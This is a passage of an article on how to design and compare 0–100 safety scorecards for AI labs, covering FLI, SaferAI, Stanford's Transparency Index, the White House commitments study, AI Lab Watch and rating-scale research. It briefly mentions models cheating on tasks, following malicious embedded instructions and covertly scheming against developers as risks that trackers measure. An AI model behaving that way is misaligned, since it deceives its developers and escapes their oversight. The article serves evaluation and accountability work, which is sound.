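# How to rate AI labs on a 0–100 scorecard, and how far the scores can be compared

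## What AI lab scorecards are and who publishes them

An AI lab scorecard is a table in which an outside group scores companies that build advanced AI systems on how they handle matters such as safety, security or openness. Most of them develop large general-purpose models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a changing set of others. The scorers usually work at nonprofits or universities. They read the companies' published material, such as safety policies, research papers and technical reports for new models, and some also send the companies a questionnaire. They then turn their findings into grades or numbers.

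AI lab scorecards rate companies, not individual models. Gray Swan, a startup, runs a tracker of the models themselves. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, it covers measures such as how often a model cheats on a task or follows malicious instructions in a text it processes. A company with a well-behaved model but no published safety policy would do well on Gray Swan's tracker and badly on most lab scorecards.

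### One row of a scorecard

Take an invented company, Lab A, which publishes a lot about its own work. One row of a scorecard might look like this:

| Lab | Dimension | Score (0–100) | Confidence level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A (invented) | Outside testing | 75 | High | Two dated sources |

The raters score a lab on broad qualities called *dimensions*, such as outside testing and governance. A dimension is too broad to score directly, so the raters break it into *indicators*, which are specific questions or practices. Two indicators for outside testing are whether anyone outside Lab A tested its newest model before release, and whether the testers could publish what they found without asking permission.

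The *rubric* is the set of written rules for which evidence earns which score. Its most important parts are the *anchors*, which describe what a lab has to show to receive a particular score. For a 75 on outside testing, the anchor might require that outside testers examined every major model before release and published most of their results. For a 25, a single outside test might be enough, even if only the lab itself has described it. Without anchors, a score would reflect only the rater's impression of the lab. Two raters who apply the same anchors to the same evidence should give similar scores.

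The word "high" in the row is the *confidence level*, which is separate from the score and indicates how far the 75 could be wrong given the evidence. Suppose the two sources are a report that the outside testers published in March 2026 and Lab A's own account from April, and that they agree. A rater would then be surprised to learn that the right answer was 40. If the rater had only a paragraph in a press release, a generous reading might still produce a 75, but the confidence level should be low. The score should also have an *evidence record* that gives the source, its date, the passage the rater relied on, and the reasoning that leads from the passage to the number.

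A second invented company, Lab B, publishes little, so the rater may not find enough information to give a score. The entry is then *unknown*, which is different from 0.

Raters usually then combine the rows into a *total score*. If Lab A gets 75 for outside testing, 40 for governance and 80 for information sharing, a plain average gives 65. If outside testing counts twice, the total becomes 67.5, although nothing about Lab A has changed. The total is easy to quote, but a reader who sees only the 65 can't tell that Lab A scored lowest on governance.

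### Absolute scores and relative rankings

Lab A's 75 is an *absolute score*. The raters got it by comparing Lab A with the anchors, so it doesn't depend on how other labs perform. A *relative ranking* only puts the labs in order and doesn't measure how good any of them is.

Ranks alone don't show how well labs scored or how far apart they are. Three labs ranked first, second and third could have scores of 90, 88 and 20, in which case the top two are close to interchangeable and the third has a serious problem. They could also have scores of 12, 11 and 10, in which case all three are doing badly and their order may well depend on how one rater read one ambiguous paragraph. A lab's rank can also change because of what happens to other labs. If the second lab collapses, the third moves up without having done anything.

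Absolute scores give readers more information than ranks, because readers can work out the ranking from the scores but not the scores from the ranking. A ranking can still be reliable when disagreement about strictness would make the scores misleading, since a uniformly harsh panel lowers every score without changing the order. Some decisions are also comparative, such as which of two labs to buy from.

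"Absolute" here means measured against one publisher's anchors. A 34 on one scorecard isn't necessarily worse than a 60 on another, because the two publishers may assess different things and set different standards.

### The main scorecards

The best-known scorecard is probably the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts read the evidence on nine companies and give each company letter grades in six areas, which range from current harms to "existential safety", roughly whether a company has a credible plan for keeping very advanced AI under control. These areas, which FLI calls domains, are dimensions in the sense used above, and they contain 37 indicators. The latest edition dates from July 2026 and has a *cut-off date* of 3 June, meaning that the raters did not count evidence from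 after that day. Overall grades ran from C+ for Anthropic to F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The evidence included results from tests of the companies' models, so the index partly scores models as well as companies.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, publishes much narrower ratings. They currently cover only a company's frontier safety framework, the policy that sets out how the company will identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of these policies from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria (indicators, in the terms used here). They derived the criteria from risk management in fields like aviation and nuclear power and call them aspirational, so low totals were to be expected. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. But a company that adopted its peers' best existing practice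 on every criterion would get 54%.

SaferAI's 34% rating for Anthropic applies to the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, the company in third place, as Stelling and colleagues disclose.

SaferAI has also changed its method. Its first ratings, released in October 2024, drew on all of a company's public documents. Its founder, Siméon Campos, told Chow (2024) that their purpose was to develop a clear standard for how companies handle risk. An earlier SaferAI scale ran to 5, and in *Towards quantitative AI risk management* the group reserved the label "strong" for grades above 4.

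Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models publishes *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) with colleagues at MIT and Princeton. (Foundation models are the large models on which many AI products run.) The index scores companies on 100 indicators of *disclosure*, meaning what a company makes public or tells the raters about its practices, such as where the training data came from, how large the model is, and how people use it. The series began in 2023, and the latest edition came out in December 2025. In that edition, IBM got 95 out of 100, xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14, and the mean across 13 companies was 41. The scores measure how much a company reveals, so a company could do well by describing a poor practice in full.

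The fourth scorecard is a one-off study of whether AI companies kept their voluntary commitments to the White House. Sixteen companies signed the eight commitments in 2023 and 2024, agreeing, for example, to let outsiders probe their models for dangerous behaviour and to protect the files that contain the trained model. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public documents from each company that would justify a yes. OpenAI scored 83%, the average was 53%, and Apple came last with 13%. Apple signed only in July 2024, so it had about five months to produce evidence before the cut-off date of 31 December. An indicator was also marked no if the search found no relevant document.

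AI Lab Watch is a website by Zach Stein-Perlman, who rebuilt it from scratch in May 2025. As of 13 July 2025, AI Lab Watch (2025) rated seven companies on a percentage scale, from Anthropic at 27% to DeepSeek at 1%. Each score combines seven weighted categories. Risk assessment counts for 27% of the total and prevention of scheming (a model covertly working against its developers) for 21%, so the site puts far more weight on catastrophic risk than Stanford's index does. These scores are old for this field and don't reflect what the companies have done since.

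In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. When a commenter asked why the site then had so many numbers, he answered that they were much better than nothing and conveyed a lot of real information. Another reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% meant. Any publisher of a 0–100 scale should expect this question, which anchors are used to answer.

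There are other scorecards besides these five. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* mentions an April 2026 risk-management assessment from the University of California, Berkeley, which covers labs including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But the five differ enough to show why a score on one can't be converted into a score on another. Anthropic comes first on three lists, with a C+ from FLI, 34% from SaferAI and 27% from AI Lab Watch.

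### Who uses the scores

The publishers hope first that the labs will read their scorecards. The Future of Life Institute aims to create reputational pressure by making safety practices "visible and comparable", and it gives each company a list of improvements. Stelling and colleagues make a similar case and add that when one lab follows a practice, it is harder for another to claim that the practice is impossible. They also name regulators, investors, businesses that build on a lab's models, and campaigning organisations as outside audiences.

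Regulators need the most detail. A California law, SB-53, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own safety framework, although it remains unclear what would count as a violation. A total score of 34% is of little use to an official deciding such a case. The official needs the individual indicator, with the wording of the promise and the rater's interpretation of it, which SaferAI supplies for all 780 pairs of company and criterion. Campaigners want to compare labs more broadly, because if every lab scores near zero on the same indicator, that is an argument for a new rule.

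Investors want to know how exposed they are to AI-related risks, and businesses that build on a lab's model want to know what operational or legal trouble they might inherit. For both, a lab's weakest dimension is likely to matter more than its average. For example, Lab A's total of 65 would reassure an investor who should be asking about its governance score of 40.

Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public assessments particularly when their reputation affects recruitment. Someone with offers from two labs could use a ranking to compare them, but would probably care more about a few specific entries, such as whether employees can report a safety problem without punishment. The Future of Life Institute asks companies about whistleblower protections in its survey, and its 2026 recommendations for Meta include strengthening them.

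Forecasters are not on SaferAI's list. They could use lab scores, but this is not an established practice. They would need a question with a definite answer, such as whether Lab A will score above 80 on outside testing in the next edition, and a rubric that stays the same between editions. In 2025, Stanford CRFM made the criteria for several indicators stricter and the mean score fell by 17 points, so a forecaster who had predicted steady progress could have been wrong partly because the rubric changed.

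Journalists want a result that fits in a sentence, and how well this works depends on the result they choose. Reporting on SaferAI's ratings of July 2025, Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) led with the absolute finding that even the companies known for their interest in safety were doing poorly. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported both the ranking and the grade from FLI, with Anthropic first but getting only a C+.

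Ranks alone are riskier because they hide the size of the gaps between labs. On FLI's numerical scale, where an A is worth 4.0, third-placed Google DeepMind has 2.01 and fourth-placed Meta has 1.32, a gap of 0.69. Z.ai in fifth and Alibaba Cloud in sixth are only 0.01 apart, at 0.88 and 0.87. *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, a syndicated story carried by NDTV, relies almost entirely on the ranking and puts DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth. FLI's own table has them the other way round, with Z.ai at 0.88 and DeepSeek at 0.47. The story also contradicts itself by placing DeepSeek just behind seventh-placed xAI in another passage. Somebody would probably have caught the error if the scores had been printed next to the ranks.

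## Deciding what to rate

Raters have to decide what their scores measure before they write any anchors. A score for "outside testing" could describe what a lab promises in its documents, how much it discloses, what it does, or what results follow. Each option leads to a different question about the invented Lab A.

| What the score is about | Question for Lab A (invented) |
|---|---|
| Promises | Does Lab A's policy commit it to outside testing before each release? |
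| Disclosure | Has Lab A published who tested its newest model and what they found? |
| Practice | Did outsiders test the model before release, with enough time and access to find problems? |
| Results | Did the released model turn out to have dangerous abilities that the testers missed? |

Lab A could do well on any one row and badly on the rest. For example, its staff might ignore an excellent policy, or outsiders might test its model thoroughly under a confidentiality agreement that stops anyone from publishing anything.

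### The Grok 4 case

Elon Musk's company xAI, for example, committed in its safety framework to share the results of its model evaluations. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. A rater who scores promises would give xAI some credit for the commitment. A rater who scores disclosure would find no model card to credit at release. A rater who scores practice would not know what score to give, because xAI may have run the tests and kept the results to itself.

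Scoring results would give yet another answer. When Grok 4 came out, xAI's framework was still a draft, which set thresholds at specific levels of dangerous capability. The final version, released in August, omitted them. Stelling and colleagues, citing AI Lab Watch, add that Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. Someone who read only the final version would find no thresholds for Grok 4 to have exceeded.

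SaferAI's framework ratings cover only what companies promise to do. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that this can overrate a company that makes detailed commitments but follows them poorly, and underrate one that has strong internal practices but thin documents. They also check only whether a process appears in the framework, not how good it is. A company can therefore score well for defining capability thresholds even if it sets them too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

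Scores for disclosure can differ just as much from practice. In 2025 the Foundation Model Transparency Index began giving companies the point on some indicators if they said they lacked the information and named the party that held it. A developer that trains on rented computers, for example, may not know how much energy the training used. This rule is reasonable for rating openness but would make no sense for rating environmental performance.

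Most readers probably care most about results, but these are slow to arrive and depend partly on luck. A careless lab can go years without an accident, and a careful lab with a billion users will still see plenty of misuse. Tests of released models provide evidence sooner, and the Future of Life Institute uses them, but they reflect the model's abilities as well as the lab's conduct. A sensible default is to score practice wherever outsiders can see enough of it, and to keep promises and disclosure as separate dimensions, labeled as such.

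### Company, model or document

Raters also have to choose a unit, the thing that receives the score. SaferAI scores a document. The Transparency Index lists scores by company, but most of its questions concern one flagship model per company. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* explains that using a single model makes the assessment easier and more standardized.

The choice of flagship then matters a great deal. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used each company's flagship as of May 2025, which for xAI was Grok 3. xAI's score of 14 out of 100 therefore doesn't reflect the missing model card for Grok 4, although the index came out five months after Grok 4 did. Mistral's flagship changed between editions from a model whose weights (the files that contain the trained model) anyone could download to a closed one, so Mistral lost the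 point for open weights. A reader who takes the score as a verdict on the company can't tell from this whether Mistral still releases other models openly.

Rating companies and models on the same scorecard causes further problems. In the White House commitments study, Wang and colleagues rate the company on some indicators, such as whether it takes steps to protect children, and its flagship model on others, such as how the company secures the weights. Some indicators don't apply to every model. Four of the 30 concern marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them. Anthropic makes no audio or image models, so it received all four points automatically. Its published score is 24 out of 30, or 80%. Without those four indicators, it would be 20 out of 26, or 77%.

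That is a small change, but Palantir's is larger. The study gives two averages for the security of model weights, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The difference is exactly what changing Palantir's score from 0 to full marks would produce. The text lists Palantir among the companies with 0 on this commitment, but the table of scores gives it full marks. Its total is 37% with the 0 and 47% with full marks. The raters may at some stage have treated the question as not applicable to Palantir and awarded the points by default, as they did for Anthropic.

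It is safer to state in every indicator what is being rated, and to leave out questions that don't apply to a lab so that they count neither for nor against it. For example, the indicator "Did outsiders test the model?" should specify which model. If outsiders tested Lab A's flagship but not its cheaper, more widely used model, an indicator that covers every major release would show the difference.

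### The Transparency Index and its 100 narrow questions

The Transparency Index divides its indicators into three domains. The 34 *upstream* indicators cover what went into building a model, such as data, computing power and energy. The 30 *model* indicators cover the model's properties, abilities, risks and safeguards, and how the company released it. The 36 *downstream* indicators cover what happens after release, including who uses the model, what the company forbids users to do with it, and whether the company has published a policy to protect whistleblowers.

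A disclosure earns one point if it meets an indicator's condition and none otherwise, and the points add up to a score out of 100. Each indicator has a name, a short definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a satisfactory answer. In 2025, Wan and colleagues first included these examples in the template they gave companies, and they found that the answers became more uniform. Almost every answer from IBM, the top scorer, followed the example's format. This makes scoring easier, but it also favours companies that make the effort to learn what the raters want.

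The indicator on capabilities shows how much the pass condition matters. Earlier editions gave a point for "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities", so companies could earn it with descriptions as broad as "text generation", which tell a reader almost nothing about a language model. The 2025 edition requires companies to list the capabilities they specifically optimised for during post-training, when they refine a model after its initial training on large amounts of data. To pass, a company now has to reveal something about its own decisions. A rater can check that the list exists and is specific, but not that it is complete.

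Wan and colleagues also narrowed some questions that no company had answered. They now ask for the five largest sources of a given type of data, where earlier editions asked about every source. A company can claim that outsiders can reproduce its evaluations only if it publishes the code and prompts.

Because every indicator is worth one point, the number of indicators on a topic works as a weight. The index has twelve indicators on how companies acquire data and three on accountability, so data acquisition counts four times as much. The upstream domain makes up a third of the total, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of its 34 points. If the index had only ten upstream indicators, these companies could have looked far more open without disclosing anything more. Raters should recognize that they are already setting weights when they choose the indicators.

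### How the White House study made vague pledges scoreable

Wang and colleagues had less freedom in choosing what to rate, because the White House and the companies had already worded the eight commitments. The commitments did not specify what would count as keeping them. One reads, in part, "Companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and the same sentence also covers safety research, privacy and the protection of children.

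Wang and colleagues turned such pledges into indicators in three steps. They took phrases word for word from the commitments, made each one a yes-or-no question, and wrote criteria for a yes. This sentence yielded four indicators, including "does the company empower its trust and safety teams?" For a yes on this one, a company must explicitly identify such a team, and its documents must show that the team has adequate resources, the authority to deal with risks, or both.

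A rater can use these criteria to separate cases that sound alike. Google and Inflection passed because their documents showed trust and safety checks built into the process before a launch, and teams authorised to use a full range of tools against malicious actors. Amazon failed because it described training its employees in fairness and privacy, which isn't evidence that a safety team has any power. Adobe failed too, because there was no clear evidence that its AI ethics engineering team had authority.

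The criteria still leave room for argument. Raters must judge what counts as "adequate" resources, and the study's appendix defines empowerment as resources *and* authority, a stricter condition than the one in the main text. When two raters independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, they agreed on 75.6%. For the Transparency Index in 2025, agreement was 89.4%. The two projects differ in other ways, but Wang and colleagues name the ambiguous wording of the pledges as a main source of disagreement. They also refined the criteria during scoring to address disagreements. That probably improved the wording, but they wrote some of the rules after seeing the evidence they were scoring.

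OpenAI's 83% means it passed 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple's 13% means it passed 4. Neither figure is the share of promises the company kept. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish anything, so a company could keep a pledge in private and still get a zero.

Raters can also change a pledge's meaning by splitting it into separate indicators. The companies promised either to set up rewards for people who report weaknesses in their AI systems or to include those systems in an existing reward programme. The study has a separate indicator for each option. Adobe chose the second, which seems to be all the pledge required, but scored 50% on that commitment.

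### An early proposal with broader criteria

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, went in the opposite direction. They proposed seven broad criteria for judging a company's safety framework, each graded from A to F:

- credibility and robustness, which concern whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it;
- feasibility, compliance and empowerment, which concern whether the company is likely to follow it;
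- transparency and external scrutiny, which concern whether outsiders can check.

The 21 indicators under them are prompts for the grader. Under robustness, for example, the grader considers whether the framework has safety margins and uses several overlapping methods, and whether the company has stress-tested it and keeps it up to date. The grader then gives one letter for robustness as a whole. An A means any further improvement would be marginal and the company's effort clearly matches the stakes.

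Expert grading can catch problems that a checklist misses. A company that set its capability thresholds too high could still pass a checklist item on whether thresholds exist, but an expert grading credibility should notice the problem. However, the grade depends heavily on the expert. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung acknowledge that many of their criteria are hard to measure objectively, that few people have the expertise to apply them, and that graders may struggle to tell the middle grades apart. They also advise against a single overall grade, because a framework with an F for credibility and robustness and an A for everything else would not deserve praise.

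Some of their indicators cannot be assessed from public documents, such as whether the people who carry out the framework have incentives to comply with it. An auditor who can interview staff and read confidential files could find this out. The paper suggests audits as one way to apply the rubric, alongside expert surveys and structured rounds of grading and discussion. It only illustrates the grades on five hypothetical frameworks, so it offers no evidence of how closely real graders would agree.

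Narrow questions are the better starting point for a 0–100 scorecard based on public evidence, because readers can check them one at a time. One or two broader judgements per dimension can then cover quality, provided the anchors describe what each level looks like.

### Testing a proposed indicator

*Can outsiders observe it?* Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that companies run programmes to detect insiders who might steal or leak model weights. Nearly every company failed, but a company with a good programme has sensible reasons not to describe it, so an indicator like this mostly measures willingness to disclose. A rater could instead ask whether an independent auditor has confirmed that the programme exists, which a company can reveal without helping a thief.

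*Does it separate labs?* All 16 companies passed the White House indicator on reporting their models' capabilities, and none passed the one on helping citizens understand the technology, so neither indicator affects the ranking. An indicator that every company passes can usually be dropped, but one that every company fails may be worth keeping on an absolute scale if the practice matters and is feasible, because it shows that no company meets the standard. For example, no company in the Transparency Index adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the tests on which it reports results, and anyone who relies on those results would want to know.

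*Does it count the same fact twice?* In the White House study, companies generally got two points for belonging to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. One was for sharing information with other companies, and the other was for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. The study then reports a mean score of 74.4% for members and 40.7% for other companies. Double counting explains only a small part of that gap, because two indicators out of 30 are worth less than 7 percentage points. But on a dimension with five indicators, the same mistake would change a score by 20 points. Raters can find such overlaps by listing the evidence they expect to use for each indicator and looking for documents or memberships that appear more than once.

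*Is it relevant to the quality named in the heading?* Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, though they note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. Their rule of crediting constructive steps despite contrary conduct is consistent, but it means the point shows only that Meta did something in this area. A useful check is to imagine a lab that passes the indicator but is still bad at what the indicator is meant to measure. If Lab A could pass an outside-testing indicator by giving a friendly consultant one afternoon with its model, the indicator needs a condition about time, access or independence.

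## Writing the descriptions that fix each score

After choosing their indicators, raters have to write an anchor, a description that fixes what the score means, for each score they want to award. Anchors are harder to write than they look, and psychologists who study how managers rate their staff have worked on the problem since the 1960s.

### Where anchored scales come from

Two supervisors who each give a nurse 5 out of 7 for judgement may mean quite different things. In *Retranslation of Expectations* (1963), the psychologists Patricia Cain Smith and Lorne Kendall proposed fixing this by tying points on the scale to examples of behaviour that a rater could expect from the person. A score near the top of the judgement scale might be tied to the statement that the nurse "could be expected to call the doctor as soon as a patient's readings start to drift" (an invented example). Psychologists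 now call scales of this kind behaviourally anchored rating scales.

Smith and Kendall collected examples from people who knew the work, then weeded out the bad ones. The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. People who know the job name the qualities that matter and write examples of good, middling and poor behaviour for each.
2. A different group gets the examples in mixed order, without the headings, and assigns each one to a quality. The developers drop any example that the group can't agree on. This is the "retranslation" of the title, by analogy with translating a text into another language and back to see whether the meaning survives.
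3. Judges place each remaining example on the numerical scale. The developers drop those on which the judges differ widely, and the average placement fixes the position of the rest.

Steps 2 and 3 catch different faults. The anchor "The lab published a report on its tests" would probably fail step 2, because some people would file it under outside testing and others under disclosure. The anchor "The lab worked closely with outside experts" would pass step 2 but fail step 3, because one judge would put it at 25 and another at 75.

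*Clarifying Anchored Rating Scales Based on Performance Incidents* (Sprecher, 1965) applied the method to engineers. It also used factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding which ratings rise and fall together, to split a broad rating into separate components. A lab scorecard covers too few companies for factor analysis to work well, but two dimensions whose scores always rise and fall together may still be measuring the same thing.

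### What later studies found

Borman and Vallon (1974), in *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed*, found that when raters borrowed anchors from somebody else, the anchored scale was not clearly better than a plain numerical one. Pairs of supervisors in two large hospitals rated their nurses on Smith and Kendall's anchored scale and on a simpler numerical scale. With the anchored scale, the supervisors agreed with each other slightly more and felt slightly more confident. But with the numerical scale, they were significantly less lenient, and they were better at telling strong nurses from weak ones.

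Borman and Vallon suggest two reasons. The supervisors had no part in writing the anchors, and some anchors may not have suited the new hospitals. Both could easily apply to lab scorecards. The Future of Life Institute grades Chinese and American companies together and warns its graders that voluntary commitments are common in the United States, while draft laws and government standards are common in China. An anchor written for American companies, such as "has published its own safety policy", could be a poor fit for a company that sends its main safety documents to a regulator.

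The wording of anchors can also distort ratings. *Behavioral Anchors as a Source of Bias in Rating* (1987) reports an experiment in which 180 people rated videotaped lectures. The rating scales contained examples of good or bad behaviour that had occurred on the tapes but did not represent the lecturer's overall performance. The ratings shifted towards these examples. Reading the scale before or after watching made no detectable difference, which suggests that the examples changed what people remembered rather than what they noticed.

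This is a reason to write a lab scorecard's anchors as general conditions. If the anchor for 75 includes the example "such as early access for a government institute", a lab that did exactly that once may get a 75 even if it released four other models untested. The experiment also supports scoring with the documents open, since a rater who works from memory is more likely to misremember.

These studies are about people rating other people, and even there the evidence is narrower than it seems. *Behavioral expectation scales versus nonanchored and trait rating systems*, a study of sales staff, notes that many earlier comparisons had students rate their teachers, and only a handful of sound ones used managers and subordinates. The findings may not transfer in detail to experts reading company documents. Better agreement among raters is a weaker reason to use anchors on a lab scorecard than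 the fact that readers can look up what a 75 required and check whether the lab did it.

A publisher could test its anchors by copying the design of *An empirical comparison of the relative effects of rater response biases* (1974), which compared ratings of the same dimensions with and without behavioural anchors. Half the panel would score the labs using the anchors, and the other half would see only the names of the indicators. If raters with the anchors disagree with one another as much as raters without them, the anchors need rewriting.

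### SaferAI's seven levels

SaferAI's framework ratings have the most detailed published scale among the main lab scorecards. Stelling and colleagues wrote one set of seven descriptions and applied it to all 65 criteria. Each description has two parts, which are easier to see side by side:

| Score | How much the framework says | How far the company has got |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Doesn't mention the criterion | No sign that the company has considered it |
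| 10% | Barely acknowledges it | Aware of the idea, with almost no detail on implementation or planning |
| 25% | Limited information | Has started to think about implementation |
| 50% | Decent information | Partly implemented in a structured way, with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail | Implementation appears thorough, with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail | Implementation appears complete, robust and mature |
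| 100% | Exceptional depth | Exemplary implementation, to the highest possible standard |

The steps are 10 points at the two ends and mostly 25 in the middle. Stelling and colleagues explain that telling absence from minimal presence takes more precision than telling middling levels apart. That makes sense for a field in which most scores are near the bottom, but it doesn't justify separating 90% from 100%, a distinction few raters could apply consistently. Awkwardly, the 10% level also means that a framework that named all 65 practices and described none of them would score 10% overall, ahead of Cohere's 8%.

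The bigger weakness is that the two columns can imply different scores for the same lab. Suppose Lab A writes three careful pages about an internal audit team it hasn't hired yet, while Lab B has had such a team for years and gives it one sentence. Lab A deserves about 75% and Lab B about 10% under the left-hand column, but the right-hand column reverses the order. The scale has no rule for choosing between the columns, and SaferAI's raters can't observe implementation because they read only the frameworks. In practice, they must rely mostly on the left-hand column.

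Stelling and colleagues concede that the boundary between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) isn't always sharp. They deal with this partly by giving each criterion a checklist. To pass the one on risk tolerance, for example, a framework must clearly state the most risk the company will accept in each area, either as a figure, such as an amount of economic damage for hacking or a number of deaths for biological weapons, or as a scenario. A reader can check whether the document does this. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerances, often because they used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

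For example, on the criterion of having an executive in charge of risk, Anthropic got 75% for documenting such a position in detail. G42, Cohere and Microsoft got 25% for mentioning an adjacent role without describing it. The median was 0%. These differences are fairly easy to defend, mainly because the practice is concrete.

SaferAI's raters also give "we may consider" a lower score than "we will", because outsiders can't hold a company to a discretionary phrase. Anyone scoring promises should probably do the same.

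### The Future of Life Institute's grade descriptions

The Future of Life Institute gives its expert graders a short description of each letter grade. Slightly condensed, the descriptions for Risk Assessment and Current Harms in the 2026 edition run as follows:

| Grade | Risk Assessment | Current Harms |
|---|---|---|
| A | Comprehensive, state-of-the-art testing with strong validity, reproducibility and independent review; no potential for serious harm | No meaningful safety failures; strong resistance to attack; negligible potential for harm |
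| B | Robust assessments with good validity and elicitation; limited external review; serious harms well controlled | Rare moderate failures; high robustness; serious harms well controlled |
| C | Partial assessments with uneven validity or elicitation; little external input; serious harms mostly controlled | Occasional moderate failures; reasonable robustness; serious harms mostly controlled |
| D | Fragmented assessments with weak validity and elicitation; no external review; serious harms poorly controlled | Frequent failures; weak robustness; serious harms poorly controlled |
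| F | No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled | Widespread failures; minimal or ineffective safeguards; serious harms uncontrolled |

("Elicitation" is the effort testers make to draw out everything a model can do, so that a weak result reflects the model and not a lazy test.)

The grade descriptions differ mostly in their adjectives. On Risk Assessment, part of the difference between a B and a C is whether external review is "limited" or "little", and two sensible experts could disagree about which word fits the same evidence. The D is less open to interpretation, because a grader can establish that a company had no external review at all.

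The Risk Assessment scale also combines the quality of a lab's testing with how much harm its model could do. The Future of Life Institute defines the domain as the quality of the assessments a company carries out, but every grade description also has a clause about harm. Suppose Lab B tests nothing and its model is too weak to hurt anyone. It would get an F under the testing clause and an A under the harm clause. A lab with a very powerful model could test well and still not meet the harm clause for an A, because no testing could show that the model has "no serious harm potential". Making harm a separate indicator would fix both cases.

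Harm belongs in the Current Harms descriptions, since the domain is about outcomes. But the descriptions use "rare" and "occasional" without attaching numbers to them, although the graders had plenty of numerical data. On Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark, which runs from 0 to 1, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.97 and Mistral Large 0.67. The description for a B could have required a score of at least 0.9. That couldn't have been the only condition, because graders also weighed matters such as privacy, safety incidents and military use. Alibaba Cloud got a C- in the domain even though its Qwen model had the highest benchmark score, 0.98.

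SaferAI's descriptions are vague too, but its raters apply them to one narrow practice at a time. A grader on the Future of Life Institute's panel has to match a single description to nine indicators, with no fixed weights among them. Graders can also add a plus or a minus, so five descriptions have to cover thirteen possible grades, and each expert decides what separates a C+ from a C. The Future of Life Institute offers the scales as an aid to consistency and relies on the panel's judgement for the rest. That is a reasonable use of seven experts, but an outsider who disagrees with a grade has very little to check it against.

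### What 100 should mean

The top anchor affects every score below it. SaferAI's standard, borrowed from older high-risk industries, left the median company with 18%. Even the 54% for copying every peer's best practice, which Stelling and colleagues call the "peer ceiling", is far from 100%, and the ceiling varies a lot by dimension:

| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
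| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The simplest argument for setting the top of the scale so high is that the labs themselves say their products could cause catastrophes. If they are right, regulators and investors may reasonably expect the sort of assurance they get from a nuclear operator, and a scale that gave 100 to the best AI lab would hide how far that lab is from providing it.

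Defining 100 by outside standards also keeps it fixed when the labs get worse. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to unilaterally pause development if they approached a danger line. If 100 meant "the best any lab does", scores would be relative to the other labs. The weakened pledges would then have lowered the standard for 100, and companies that had never made such a pledge would have gained points without improving.

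However, a demanding standard for the top score leaves the labs' scores close together. Eight of the twelve companies SaferAI rated scored between 8% and 20%. On a criterion of average weight, a disagreement over whether a passage deserves 25% or 50% moves the total by about 0.4 points, so three such disagreements can close the one-point gap between Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. Readers also tend to see percentages as exam marks, so Anthropic's 34% looks like a bad fail. Measured against the peer ceiling of 54%, Anthropic's score would be about 63% and the median about 33%, but the order of the companies would be the same.

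It also seems unfair to mark a lab down for not doing something that nobody knows how to do. Stelling and colleagues suggest that scores on risk analysis may be low partly because the methods are still being developed. In governance, companies can copy arrangements that already exist elsewhere, so the median of 20% there is a much worse result than the 17% on risk analysis, although the two numbers are close.

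On balance, a demanding description of the top score is better, provided that someone has met every condition in it, even if only in another industry. The publisher should print the peer ceiling next to the scores, as SaferAI does, so that readers can distinguish practices that labs have neglected from those that hardly exist yet.

### Scores without shared anchors

AI Lab Watch published percentages without this kind of explanation. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's post announcing the site, Anders Lindström praised the breakdown of each company's position but called it "just silly to give a score based on guesswork". Other readers voted the comment down. Lindström then asked what 100%, 50% or 37% meant, and said he genuinely wanted to know.

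None of the eight comments on the thread answers him, though some defend the numbers on other grounds. One of the site's designers, who posts as habryka, wrote that the numbers sort a huge amount of prose into categories and help people find the interesting parts, usually where the companies differ most or where scores are especially high or low. Another commenter liked that they could click through to the detail behind each block.

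These are good reasons for having numbers, but they hold even if the numbers are only roughly in order. Readers can use a score of 37% as a pointer to the text without knowing what it means, but they need to know what it means to judge whether it is acceptable or to quote it elsewhere.

The AI Daily Brief's *AI Lab Power Rankings* (2026) shows how far apart raters can end up. The newsletter rates labs out of 100 on competitive strength (not safety), using weighted categories such as computing power, business customers and momentum. Its author had several AI models score the labs and then scored them himself.

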